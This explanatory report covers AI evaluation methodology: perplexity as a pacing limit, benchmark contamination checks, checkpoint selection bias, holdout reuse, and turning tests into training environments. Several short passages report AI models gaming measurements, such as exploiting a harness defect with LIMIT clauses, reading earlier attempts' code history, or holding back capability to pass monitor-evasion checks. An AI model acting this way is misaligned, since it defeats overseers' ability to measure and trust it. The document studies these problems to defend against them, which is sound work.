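$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

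If the model gave every actual next token a probability of 0.4, its perplexity would be 2.5. The *loss* is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, here about 0.92, and lower is better. Companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would cross each one only after reaching some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, and that later training mainly puts this intelligence to use. Perplexity would then track the underlying progress better than a collection of separate benchmarks. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI published its own figures, measured on its internal source code. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman,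 argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, one of which is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

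| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. Developers usually want a benchmark score to look better than it should, but under a limit on perplexity they would want it to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick or a genuine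 choice.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company said faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged some of this. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that he names, including progress outside pretraining and comparing companies. He proposed other measurements alongside perplexity, so Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone.

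Such a limit might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open models with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that this can be assumed for the leading companies, but if it held for them too, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has fallen a lot since, so a limit would restrict more now than it would have in 2024.

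Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws, because companies could amend a weak standard once they had one. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended.

Kaplan wants to track three other things: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover much of what perplexity misses, but companies could game them too. A company could hold back a model's performance on a capability test. If a model had to fail at evading monitors before its developer could continue, the quickest way to meet that condition might be to train the model on that test. Kaplan therefore also proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies, where they could check what a model was trained on as well as how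 it scored.

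## How can training signals and measurements be kept apart?

Information can leak between training and testing through tasks, scorers and decisions. Tasks leak when the training data contains test questions or close copies. A scorer leaks when the policy is trained against the judge that will later grade it, or against one with the same faults. Decisions cause a leak when a developer uses test scores to change the model or choose a checkpoint. Preventing one kind of leak does little to prevent the others. For example, a developer who deletes every copied question from the training data can still release whichever of 20 checkpoints scored best on the test by luck.

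### Matching word sequences

Developers usually look for copied tasks by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in a test question. GPT-3's developers counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination, and GPT-4's counted a shared run of 50 characters. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that this method is still the most widely used because it is simple and works on very large datasets.

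It can mistake two different algebra questions for copies because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". It can also miss paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paraphrase a GSM8K problem that begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" as one that begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The longest run of words that the two full texts share is "muffins for her friends". Training on paraphrases like this one raised the GSM8K score of the 13-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier from 28.7% to 95.3%.

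Paraphrased test problems can enter training data by accident. The same team found reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, in a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated.

Developers can miss fewer overlaps by matching more carefully. *Olmo 3* compares the question, the answer and any accompanying passage separately, so that a matching answer can confirm a weak match on a short or edited question. It removes matches with both the training and test splits of a benchmark, because it sometimes adds training questions to a test to make it larger.

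### Nemotron 3.5's contamination judge

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, describes a check that also looks for similar meanings. It covers the post-training data and 30 benchmarks:

1. A program reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. It compares the sample with every benchmark question in two ways, by shared runs of 8 and 13 words and by *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question it shortlists the 20 or so closest samples.
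3. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each shortlisted pair. It gives the pair one of six labels and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give.
4. The program deletes the sample if the label counts as contamination and the rating is 3 or 4.

In the GSM8K problem, Janet eats three of her 16 eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the solver must work out how much she makes a day. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from NVIDIA.

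| Label | Counts as contamination? | A training sample that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | Yes | The same problem, with a comma moved |
| Paraphrase | Yes | "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day…" |
| Answer leakage | Yes | How much does Janet make in a week? (Solving it requires the daily figure, $18) |
| Method leakage | Yes | Tom's hens lay 20 eggs, he eats five, bakes with three and sells the rest for $3 each |
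| Style overlap | No | A different calculation set at a farmers' market |
| No contamination | No | A question about the French Revolution |

Method leakage is the hardest label to apply fairly. Developers who deliberately train on a benchmark's training split are mostly using problems that need the same methods as the test problems, with different numbers. If the judge rated all of these 3 or 4, a developer would have to delete most of its mathematics data. The severity rating thus determines how much practice on similar tasks is allowed, and another judge could set a different limit.

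NVIDIA tested the check on altered questions from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 for command-line work and GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science. On Terminal-Bench, word matching alone found 26% of the altered questions, embeddings alone found 61% and the judge found 87.5%. On GPQA, the judge found 79%. It wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 unrelated questions. The complete check detected over 90% of paraphrases on both benchmarks, but only 79% of translated GPQA questions.

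It removed 20,671 samples from the real data, about 0.09% of the total. These matched 6% of the benchmark questions, including a quarter of the MATH-500 problems, so a tiny share of the training data can affect a large share of one benchmark. Some of the removed samples were MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese, and a few of these asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction itself.

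The judge evaluates only the shortlist. The data contains about 23 million samples, by the reported percentages, so if a question has many near-copies, some could go unjudged. The check also doesn't cover solutions, so it misses new questions with copied answers. It can't remove what the model learned in pretraining. The 30 benchmarks exclude several on which NVIDIA reports scores, such as the coding test LiveCodeBench and the visual search test V\*.

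### New, private and altered tasks

A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend one-time exams, like the rounds of a programming contest. LiveCodeBench offers part of this benefit by dating its problems, so testers can use only those newer than the model. But this protection ends once newer models can train on the same problems. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 on problems from August 2024 to May 2025, which were at least 16 months old when it published the results.

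Even a newly written question can have an answer that is already in the model's training data. Angulo and colleagues describe a test in which a model has to predict from early evidence which gene causes a disease. If the training data includes the later discovery, the model only has to remember the answer.

A private test keeps its questions out of training data, but the public documents they are based on can still be included, as in the medical quiz example. The tester also has to send the questions to the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the questions stay private only as long as the developer doesn't keep them.

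Altered copies of old problems are much easier to produce than new problems. If Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs instead of 16, the answer changes from $18 to (20 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $26, and a model that has memorised "18" fails. Angulo and colleagues advise testers to settle on the alterations before scoring anything. A much lower score on the altered problems than on the originals suggests memorisation or a fragile method. A similar score is weaker evidence, because a model that has practised the same template with many different numbers will also pass.

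None of these measures stops an agent from finding the answer during the test. Angulo and colleagues point out that whoever runs a test has to check for this on every run, because a benchmark's designers can't know what network access or files a later tester will allow.

### Separate judges and other evidence

A developer can grade a finished policy with a different judge from the one that trained it, though the two judges may make some of the same errors. Human ratings of a sample of answers provide a further check.

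Nemotron 3.5 shows why it is worth having both a separate model judge and human votes. NVIDIA used its own reward model in chat training and measured progress on an internal chat benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the results were corrected for length. On that benchmark, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of comparisons, compared with 34.3% for the older and larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. On Text Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, the two models had similar ratings after a correction for style, with Super at 1420 ± 12 and Ultra at 1426 ± 7.

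The result isn't clear-cut, because a version of the Arena rating that adjusts for factuality favours Super by 1441 to 1386, the voters used a compressed copy of the model, and the figures are preliminary. But anyone who saw only the internal benchmark would have expected a much larger improvement than most of the votes show. Either Gemini's preferences differ from the voters', or the team's repeated use of the benchmark inflated its score.

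Asking people for reasons as well as votes gives more evidence per rating. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that judges typically gave flawed reasons for 20 to 30% of their correct verdicts. They then tested automatic detection of bad reasons on 49 hand-labelled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether a judge's reasons were sound, and 92% when it compared them with the main points of a human critique.

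Some faults leave no sign in a model's answers, so a second judge would not catch them. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes one such bug in a widely used implementation of GRPO, which corrupted the updates while the loss fell and the scores appeared to improve. A contributor found it by comparing the code with the published specification.

### The luckiest of 20 checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, each of which would get 80% of all possible questions right, and tests them on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

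$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The developer picks that checkpoint and reports about 83.3%, although it is no better than the other 19.

In practice, the checkpoints answer the same questions and tend to fail the same ones, so their errors are correlated. Let d be the share of questions on which two checkpoints differ, one right and the other wrong. With accuracy p, the correlation between their errors is

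$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

and, if every pair has the same correlation, the winner's expected advantage falls to 1.87σ√(1 − ρ). If two checkpoints differ on 8% of the questions, ρ = 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75, and the advantage is about 1.7 points instead of 3.3.

The shared part of the error remains. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores are too high by a similar amount. This inflates the score that the developer reports but doesn't affect the choice of checkpoint.

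Checkpoints differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If their true accuracies vary as much as the independent errors do, about half of the lead is genuine. Testing the winner once on questions that were not used to choose it shows how much of the lead holds up.

### How much a score changes when the test is run again

The 1.8 points include two kinds of luck: which questions are in the test, and which answers the model samples. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team measured the second kind during development by running 14 models three times on each benchmark.

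| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | 1.24 |
| IFEval | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024 (average of 32 answers per problem) | 0.54 |
| LiveCodeBench (average of 10) | 0.29 |
| MATH | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 0.22 |

If 20 equally good checkpoints were each run once on GPQA, this noise alone would give the highest-scoring one an advantage of 1.87 × 1.48 ≈ 2.8 points. On MMLU, the advantage would be 0.4 points. Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements as noise, and suspects that tests of agents vary more.

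Averaging repeated runs reduces noise in benchmark scores. LiveCodeBench was one of the noisier benchmarks until the team started averaging ten runs. The average has a standard deviation of 0.29 points, so a single run would have one of about 0.9 points (0.29 × √10) if the runs are independent. NVIDIA likewise averages eight runs of Terminal-Bench and three of SWE-bench. Repeated runs make it easier to choose between checkpoints, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

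### Many looks at one test set

The bias can grow much faster when each score influences the next attempt than when a developer tests 20 finished checkpoints and looks at the scores once. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. A contestant submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. With 500 questions and 100 random submissions, the combined answers score about 60% on the test and 50% on other questions.

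Two methods from 2015 limit what each score reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a *reusable holdout*. A program holds the test data, and the developer has a training set of the same kind. For each model that the developer asks about, the program takes these steps:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
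2. It checks whether the difference is larger than a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy plus some noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a model gets 81% on the training set and 80% on the holdout, the program usually returns 81%. If the model gets 92% and 80%, the program returns something like 80.3% and uses up one unit of the budget.

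In a simulation with random labels, a developer who used an ordinary holdout of 10,000 examples both to select features and to test the result measured an accuracy of over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. The reusable holdout prevented this overestimate. Dwork and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, every answer from the reusable holdout is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until its budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

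The proof requires far more data than any benchmark has. For 20 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, it requires about 4.5 million holdout examples. The method worked in simulation with much weaker settings than the proof requires, so it may be useful without the guarantee. The method also needs a training accuracy for comparison, which many language-model benchmarks don't have.

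Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler and needs no training set. It shows each contestant only their best score so far:

1. It scores the new submission on the hidden questions.
2. It compares this score with the contestant's previous best.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, it publishes the new score, rounded.
4. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

One version calculates the margin as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two submissions on the n questions. In the checkpoint example, where results differ on 8% of 500 questions, s is about 0.28 and the margin is about 1.3 points. If the best score so far is 80.0%, submissions that score 80.6% and 81.0% both get the reply "80.0%", and one that scores 82.2% gets "82.2%".

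For k submissions and n questions, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)<sup>1/3</sup>, while the random-guessing attack can push an ordinary leaderboard's error up to the order of (k/n)<sup>1/2</sup>. With 4,000 questions and 100 submissions, the theorem guarantees only that the Ladder's published best score is within about 20 points of the truth. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 simulated labels, the Ladder's error was far smaller than that. They also proved that no method can get the error below the order of (log k/n)<sup>1/2</sup>. The amount by which chance inflates the best checkpoint's score grows at the same rate, so the Ladder can't remove that bias.

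It has practical limits too. It doesn't help a developer find out why a checkpoint got worse. It also assumes that each contestant has one account, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten teams in one company that share their results would count as ten accounts.

Ordinary leaderboards may need less protection when nobody is attacking them. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 valid submissions from a real contest and found little overfitting and almost the same ranking under either system. The contest's 200 teams were mostly trying to predict photo quality, and they had no software making thousands of attempts for them.

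### Development and unseen benchmarks

A simpler and more common method is for developers to divide their benchmarks into two groups. *Tulu 3* (2024) used its development benchmarks, including MATH, GSM8K and IFEval, to choose data and training methods. It kept others, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unseen until the end, to find out whether those choices also helped on tests that had not influenced them.

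The split keeps a team from using the unseen benchmarks to make development decisions, but their questions can still be in the training data because the benchmarks are public. It also works only once, since after the team publishes its unseen scores, the team and others can use them to choose methods for the next model.

Open developers in 2026 document their checks for copied tasks in much more detail than *Tulu 3*'s generation did, but they don't always separate development decisions from final evaluation as strictly. The Nemotron team kept 372 validation problems apart from 2,847 training problems in a competitive-programming environment. For visual tool use, it trained a specialised model for the final model to learn from, and chose that specialised model's checkpoint by its scores on V\*, HRBench8K and BabyVision. It then reported the final model's scores on V\* and BabyVision in the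 main results. Qwen3.5 scored higher on both (91.1 against 85.6 on V\*, and 35.7 against 29.6 on BabyVision). Although the comparison doesn't favour Nemotron, both benchmarks had been used in development, and readers can tell only because NVIDIA disclosed how it chose the checkpoint.

### A protocol for one release

A developer could combine these defences by giving the final tests to an evaluation team that doesn't train the model.

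| Stage | Who sees scores | Which scores | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Nobody | None yet | The evaluation team fixes the final tests, judges, number of runs and pass marks in writing. It checks the training data for overlaps and tells the data team only which samples to delete. |
| During training | Training team | Training reward and development benchmarks | The team may look as often as it likes and change anything. |
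| Choosing a checkpoint | Evaluation team | Three nominated checkpoints on a separate selection set | It tells the training team which one won, but not the scores. |
| Final test | Evaluation team and whoever approves the release | The winner on unseen benchmarks, a private test, a second judge and a few hundred human-rated answers | The evaluation team runs everything once, with the planned number of repeats, and reads transcripts for signs that the model looked up answers. |
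| After the decision | Everyone | All final scores, with error bars | The developer states which benchmarks guided development, how many checkpoints it compared and what it checked for contamination. |

For the last step, Angulo and colleagues offer a disclosure form that allows "unknown" as a response, which is often the truthful answer when a developer has built on someone else's base model.

Keeping training signals and measurements apart is difficult when a model fails the final test, because the training team needs to know what went wrong and, for a serious safety fault, needs to see the model's answers. Once the team has used those answers to change the model, the questions belong with the development benchmarks, and the next version needs a new final test. The evaluation team should therefore write at least two final tests before training starts.

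## What skills carry over between evaluation and training work?

An evaluation team that takes no part in training still does much of the same work as the training team. Both write tasks, run a model on them and score the results. Job adverts give some idea of how AI companies divide this work.

OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* describes one job that covers both evaluation and training. The person hired builds reinforcement learning environments, studies "the science of measurement" (including how reliable evaluation methods are and how much their scores vary) and helps steer the company's largest training runs. The advert names five evaluations that people in this role built earlier: GDPval, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), PaperBench (reproducing research papers) and SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs). OpenAI apparently sees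 building benchmarks as good preparation for building training environments. That experience doesn't guarantee sound tasks, since an OpenAI audit later found faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's job listing for *Researcher, Artifacts* also combines evaluation and training. The researcher trains models to produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, builds evaluations that expose a model's failures, and turns those failures into training data. This makes each evaluation a development benchmark, so someone else has to keep the final test.

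Anthropic also has a joint role, *Research Engineer, Universes*, which covers both realistic training environments and "rigorous evaluations that measure real capability". It advertises more specialised jobs as well, including *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training* and *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*. In the table, the *harness* is the software that runs a model on its tasks and records the results.

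| | Reward Models Training | Model Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Pipelines that turn human feedback into reward models | New evaluations, the platform that runs them, and dashboards |
| A typical problem | Hardware fails during a long training run | A score looks wrong in mid-run, and someone must find out within hours whether the model, harness, data or infrastructure caused it |
| Experience sought | Python, large machine learning systems, distributed training | Python, large distributed systems, clear writing, and ideally statistics and experimental design |
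| Overlap with the other field | Measuring the quality of reward models | Testing checkpoints during reinforcement learning |

These two adverts overlap most in infrastructure, and neither has much about writing tasks. An earlier *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* advert gave more weight to measurement. It asked for experience with statistical analysis and, ideally, a background in psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests.

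Job adverts show what employers look for, but they aren't evidence of what predicts success in the job. Anthropic also encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, so the qualifications it lists are only a rough guide to what it wants.

### Who writes good tasks

Barber and Denain report from their interviews that building an environment takes mostly engineering skill, while writing good tasks for it takes other skills. One founder told them that domain knowledge and expert prompting matter more for writing tasks than machine learning skills do. A researcher added product sense, meaning knowledge of how people really use the tools. Another thought that a very heavy user of Claude Code might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of current models. One interviewee said the makers of benchmarks "that actually get used" are probably the best at writing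 tasks.

Each of these is one person's opinion, and nobody compared tasks written by different kinds of people. The remark about benchmark makers is plausible, though, because outsiders report the faults in a popular benchmark, which gives its makers a lot of practice in seeing how tasks go wrong.

Managing experts also matters. One founder said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and a researcher worried about contractors who have a language model write the tasks for them.

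### Skills that both jobs use

Evaluation and training both start with defining success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, suggests that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed. The definition also has to cover when a model should not act. Anthropic's test of web search in Claude includes questions that need a search, such as what the weather is like, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If every question needed a search, a model that always searched would get full marks, and a reward based on the same questions would train it to search every time.

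A badly written grader harms both evaluation and training. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The grader had marked 96.12 wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. If the original grader had supplied the reward, training would have penalised the model for rounding.

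The guide calls reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did, "a critical skill". Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* gives an example. Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, was about to report a large improvement in a newer model. The transcripts showed that the model had started adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries, and these clauses happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. In training, the same defect would have rewarded the model for adding LIMIT clauses.

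Both jobs also involve looking for exploits. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage because it could read the history of code changes from earlier attempts. An evaluator who learns to wipe the sandbox between attempts can do the same in training, where leftover files would do more harm.

### Skills that belong mostly to one job

Other skills matter much more in one job than in the other. The examples in the table are invented and concern an agent that handles customer service.

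| Skill | Mainly used in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Evaluation | Refunds are 60% of real requests but 20% of the test. An agent that handles 90% of refunds and 50% of other requests scores 58%, but would succeed 74% of the time in use. |
| Uncertainty | Evaluation | Deciding whether 68% against 60% on 200 tasks is a real difference |
| Validity | Evaluation | Checking that agents fail because they misread the refund policy, not because they ran out of time |
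| Comparison across models | Evaluation | Giving every model the same tools, time limit and simulated customer |
| Reward scale | Training | Keeping the bonus for politeness small enough that a polite failure never beats a blunt success |
| Difficulty mix | Training | Combining tasks that the policy passes 5% of the time with others that it passes 30% of the time |
| Throughput | Training | Keeping the processors busy while thousands of slow conversations finish |
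| Debugging a run | Training | Finding out whether the reward is flat because the tasks are too hard, the grader rejects correct answers or the update code has a bug |

Evaluation and training work overlap. Anthropic's evaluators help debug live training runs, and anyone who compares two training methods needs to know how noisy the results are. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to help simulated customers. Three runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, so the researchers couldn't treat several gains of about 3 points as real.

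### From a test to an environment

Reinforcement learning environments and agent evaluations use essentially the same code, and Prime Intellect describes them as "basically the same thing". But a good evaluation still needs a lot of work before it is a good environment.

Suppose an evaluator has a test of 200 customer-service tasks. In each one, a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as to return a kettle. The agent has an order database, some tools and a refund policy, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. The benchmark τ-bench, from the customer-service company Sierra, works much like this. To train on such tasks, the evaluator must add:

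1. New tasks. Using 150 of the 200 for training would leave a weak test. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error is 3.5 points with 200 tasks and 6.9 points with 50. It is better to keep the 200 for testing and write several hundred more.
2. A stricter grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an agent that does nothing passes the τ-bench tasks in which the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. If 20 of the 200 tasks are like this, a silent agent scores 10%. In training, it would earn full reward on every such task, so the grader should also check that the agent explained the refusal.
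3. A range of difficulty, with few tasks that the policy always passes or always fails.
4. More realistic customers, or at least a check on how far the simulated ones differ from people.

Making the customers realistic is the hardest of these. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people playing the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The models were too cooperative and tended to give all their details at once, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The people were also playing a role, so real customers may behave differently from both.

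Training a model with less clear simulated customers doesn't necessarily help. Bao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, a later version of Sierra's test, with customers who stated everything clearly. It succeeded on 53.9% of retail tasks with such customers, but on 41.2% when the researchers hid about 40% of the customers' sentences from it. A copy trained with sentences hidden in the same way scored 39.2% in that condition. On another benchmark, a smaller model did improve with a modified form of GRPO that gives separate credit to individual turns in a conversation, scoring 76.8% with unclear customers, compared with 72.0% for ordinary GRPO.

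An evaluator is likely to underestimate how much computing power training needs. According to Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, an open version of τ²-bench, one run of the airline tasks might use 60.5 million tokens, mostly text the model rereads from a cache. The airline set has 50 tasks, so each conversation uses about 1.2 million tokens. At that rate, eight attempts at each of 400 training tasks would use about 3.9 billion. An evaluator may also trust a grader too much because it worked well in testing, where no model was being trained on the grader's mistakes.

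Someone could practise this conversion with MLT-OSS's *τ²-Bench*, a copy of the benchmark's public code. It includes a reinforcement learning interface, separate training and test tasks, and a mode in which a person can play the agent. A small exercise might go like this:

1. Play five retail tasks by hand and note anything ambiguous in the policy.
2. Write one agent that stays silent, one that refuses every request and one that refunds everything. Score all three on 30 training tasks.
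3. Tighten the grader until the silent agent always fails and the other two pass only when their one response is right. Check that correct solutions still pass.
4. Run a small model eight times on each task and keep the tasks with both passes and failures.
5. Train briefly on those tasks, and compare the training reward with the score on the test tasks.

Open tools can handle the last step. inclusionAI's *Tau2 RL* wraps a τ² task in a function that runs the conversation and returns the reward, and Thinking Machines' *RL Training with Tinker + Environments Hub (Verifiers)* is a recipe for training on text environments from Prime Intellect's public collection. A short run on 30 tasks may not raise the test score, so the three bad agents' scores before and after the repair are better evidence of skill, along with a few transcripts that show why those scores changed.

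Recognising when training isn't needed is also a skill. In a session summarised in hamel.dev's *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*, Will Brown and Florian Brand of Prime Intellect recommend first reading transcripts, fixing the test and improving the harness. They would consider training only if a program can verify the answers and the model scores above 0 and below 100.

### From an environment to a test

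Suppose a training engineer starts with an environment of 2,000 generated tasks. Its grader gives 0.3 points for verifying the customer's identity, 0.3 for finding the order and 0.4 for the correct refund. Partial credit helps the agent learn, but an agent that never completes a refund can still average 0.6, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it served 60% of customers.

| The environment has | A trustworthy test needs | Likely mistake |
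|---|---|---|
| Tasks generated to suit the policy's level | About 200 tasks based on real requests, easy ones included | Testing on more tasks from the same generator |
| Part marks | The share of tasks completed, with part marks as extra detail | Reporting the average reward |
| A single score for each checkpoint | Several attempts per task, and error bars | Ranking models by differences that could be chance |
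| Settings that the engineer changes to speed up training | Fixed settings with a version number | Comparing scores from before and after a change |
| A grader checked mainly for exploits | A check for correct answers that it rejects | Blaming the agent for every failure |

Developers can avoid testing a model only on familiar tasks by keeping whole areas of work out of training. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) used only airline and retail tasks for reinforcement learning and reserved telecom and banking tasks to measure transfer.

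For error bars, the engineer should compare models task by task. Suppose agent A completes 136 of the 200 tasks and agent B completes 120, a difference of 8 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{200} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200}} \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But both agents did the same tasks. If A alone completed 30 of them and B alone completed 14, the standard error of the difference is

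$$\sqrt{\frac{(30+14)/200 - 0.08^2}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

or 3.3 points. The difference is now 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that A is better on tasks like these.

A company may also want to know how likely an agent is to succeed on all of k attempts at a task, which Anthropic's guide calls *pass^k*. If every task is equally hard, an agent with a 75% success rate has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or 42%. If the agent always completes half the tasks and completes the rest half the time, its average is still 75%, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125)/2, or 56%. The engineer therefore has to estimate pass^k from repeated attempts at each task rather than from the average.

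Evaluation settings can affect a score as much as the model does. Brown and Brand report that multiplying the time limits on Terminal-Bench 2 by five raised one score from 46.3% to 60.97%. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports scores for the same trained agents with different simulated customers. On its customer-service tasks, an agent trained with the UserRL+ method scored 19.4 with either GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 as the customer. An agent trained with the InfoPO method scored 17.0 with GPT-5.6 and 26.1 with Opus 5, so which agent scored higher depended on the model playing the customer.

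Finding correct answers that a grader has rejected requires reading the failures. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but failed because the grader checked for "1628". Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that the company has since corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks, many of them found by outside audits. Language models can help with such audits. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) used agents to collect evidence of faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and propose repairs. The maintainers reviewed the repairs and released the ones they accepted as version 2.1.

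Some failures raise questions a program can't settle. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one τ²-bench task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. Whether that counts as good service depends on what the airline wants. Zhou and colleagues found that τ-bench's pass-or-fail grade was largely unrelated to how people rated the conversations, so a test meant to measure good service needs human ratings too.

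An exercise in this direction could begin by reproducing a known result. With GPT-5 as the agent, Inspect Evals got 82.5% on the retail tasks with a standard error of 3.6 points, and the official leaderboard shows 81.6%. The engineer could then choose a customer-service environment from Prime Intellect's collection, which Prime Intellect lets people run with a single command, and do the following:

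1. Write 40 new tasks from real support requests, and have two people separately decide what counts as success in each.
2. Run two models four times on every task, and report the difference between them with a 95% interval.
3. Repeat the comparison with a different model playing the customer.
4. Read 20 failures and decide whether the agent or the test was at fault.

With only 40 tasks, the confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores may well include zero. If it does, an engineer who reports that the test can't separate the models shows more skill than one who names a winner.
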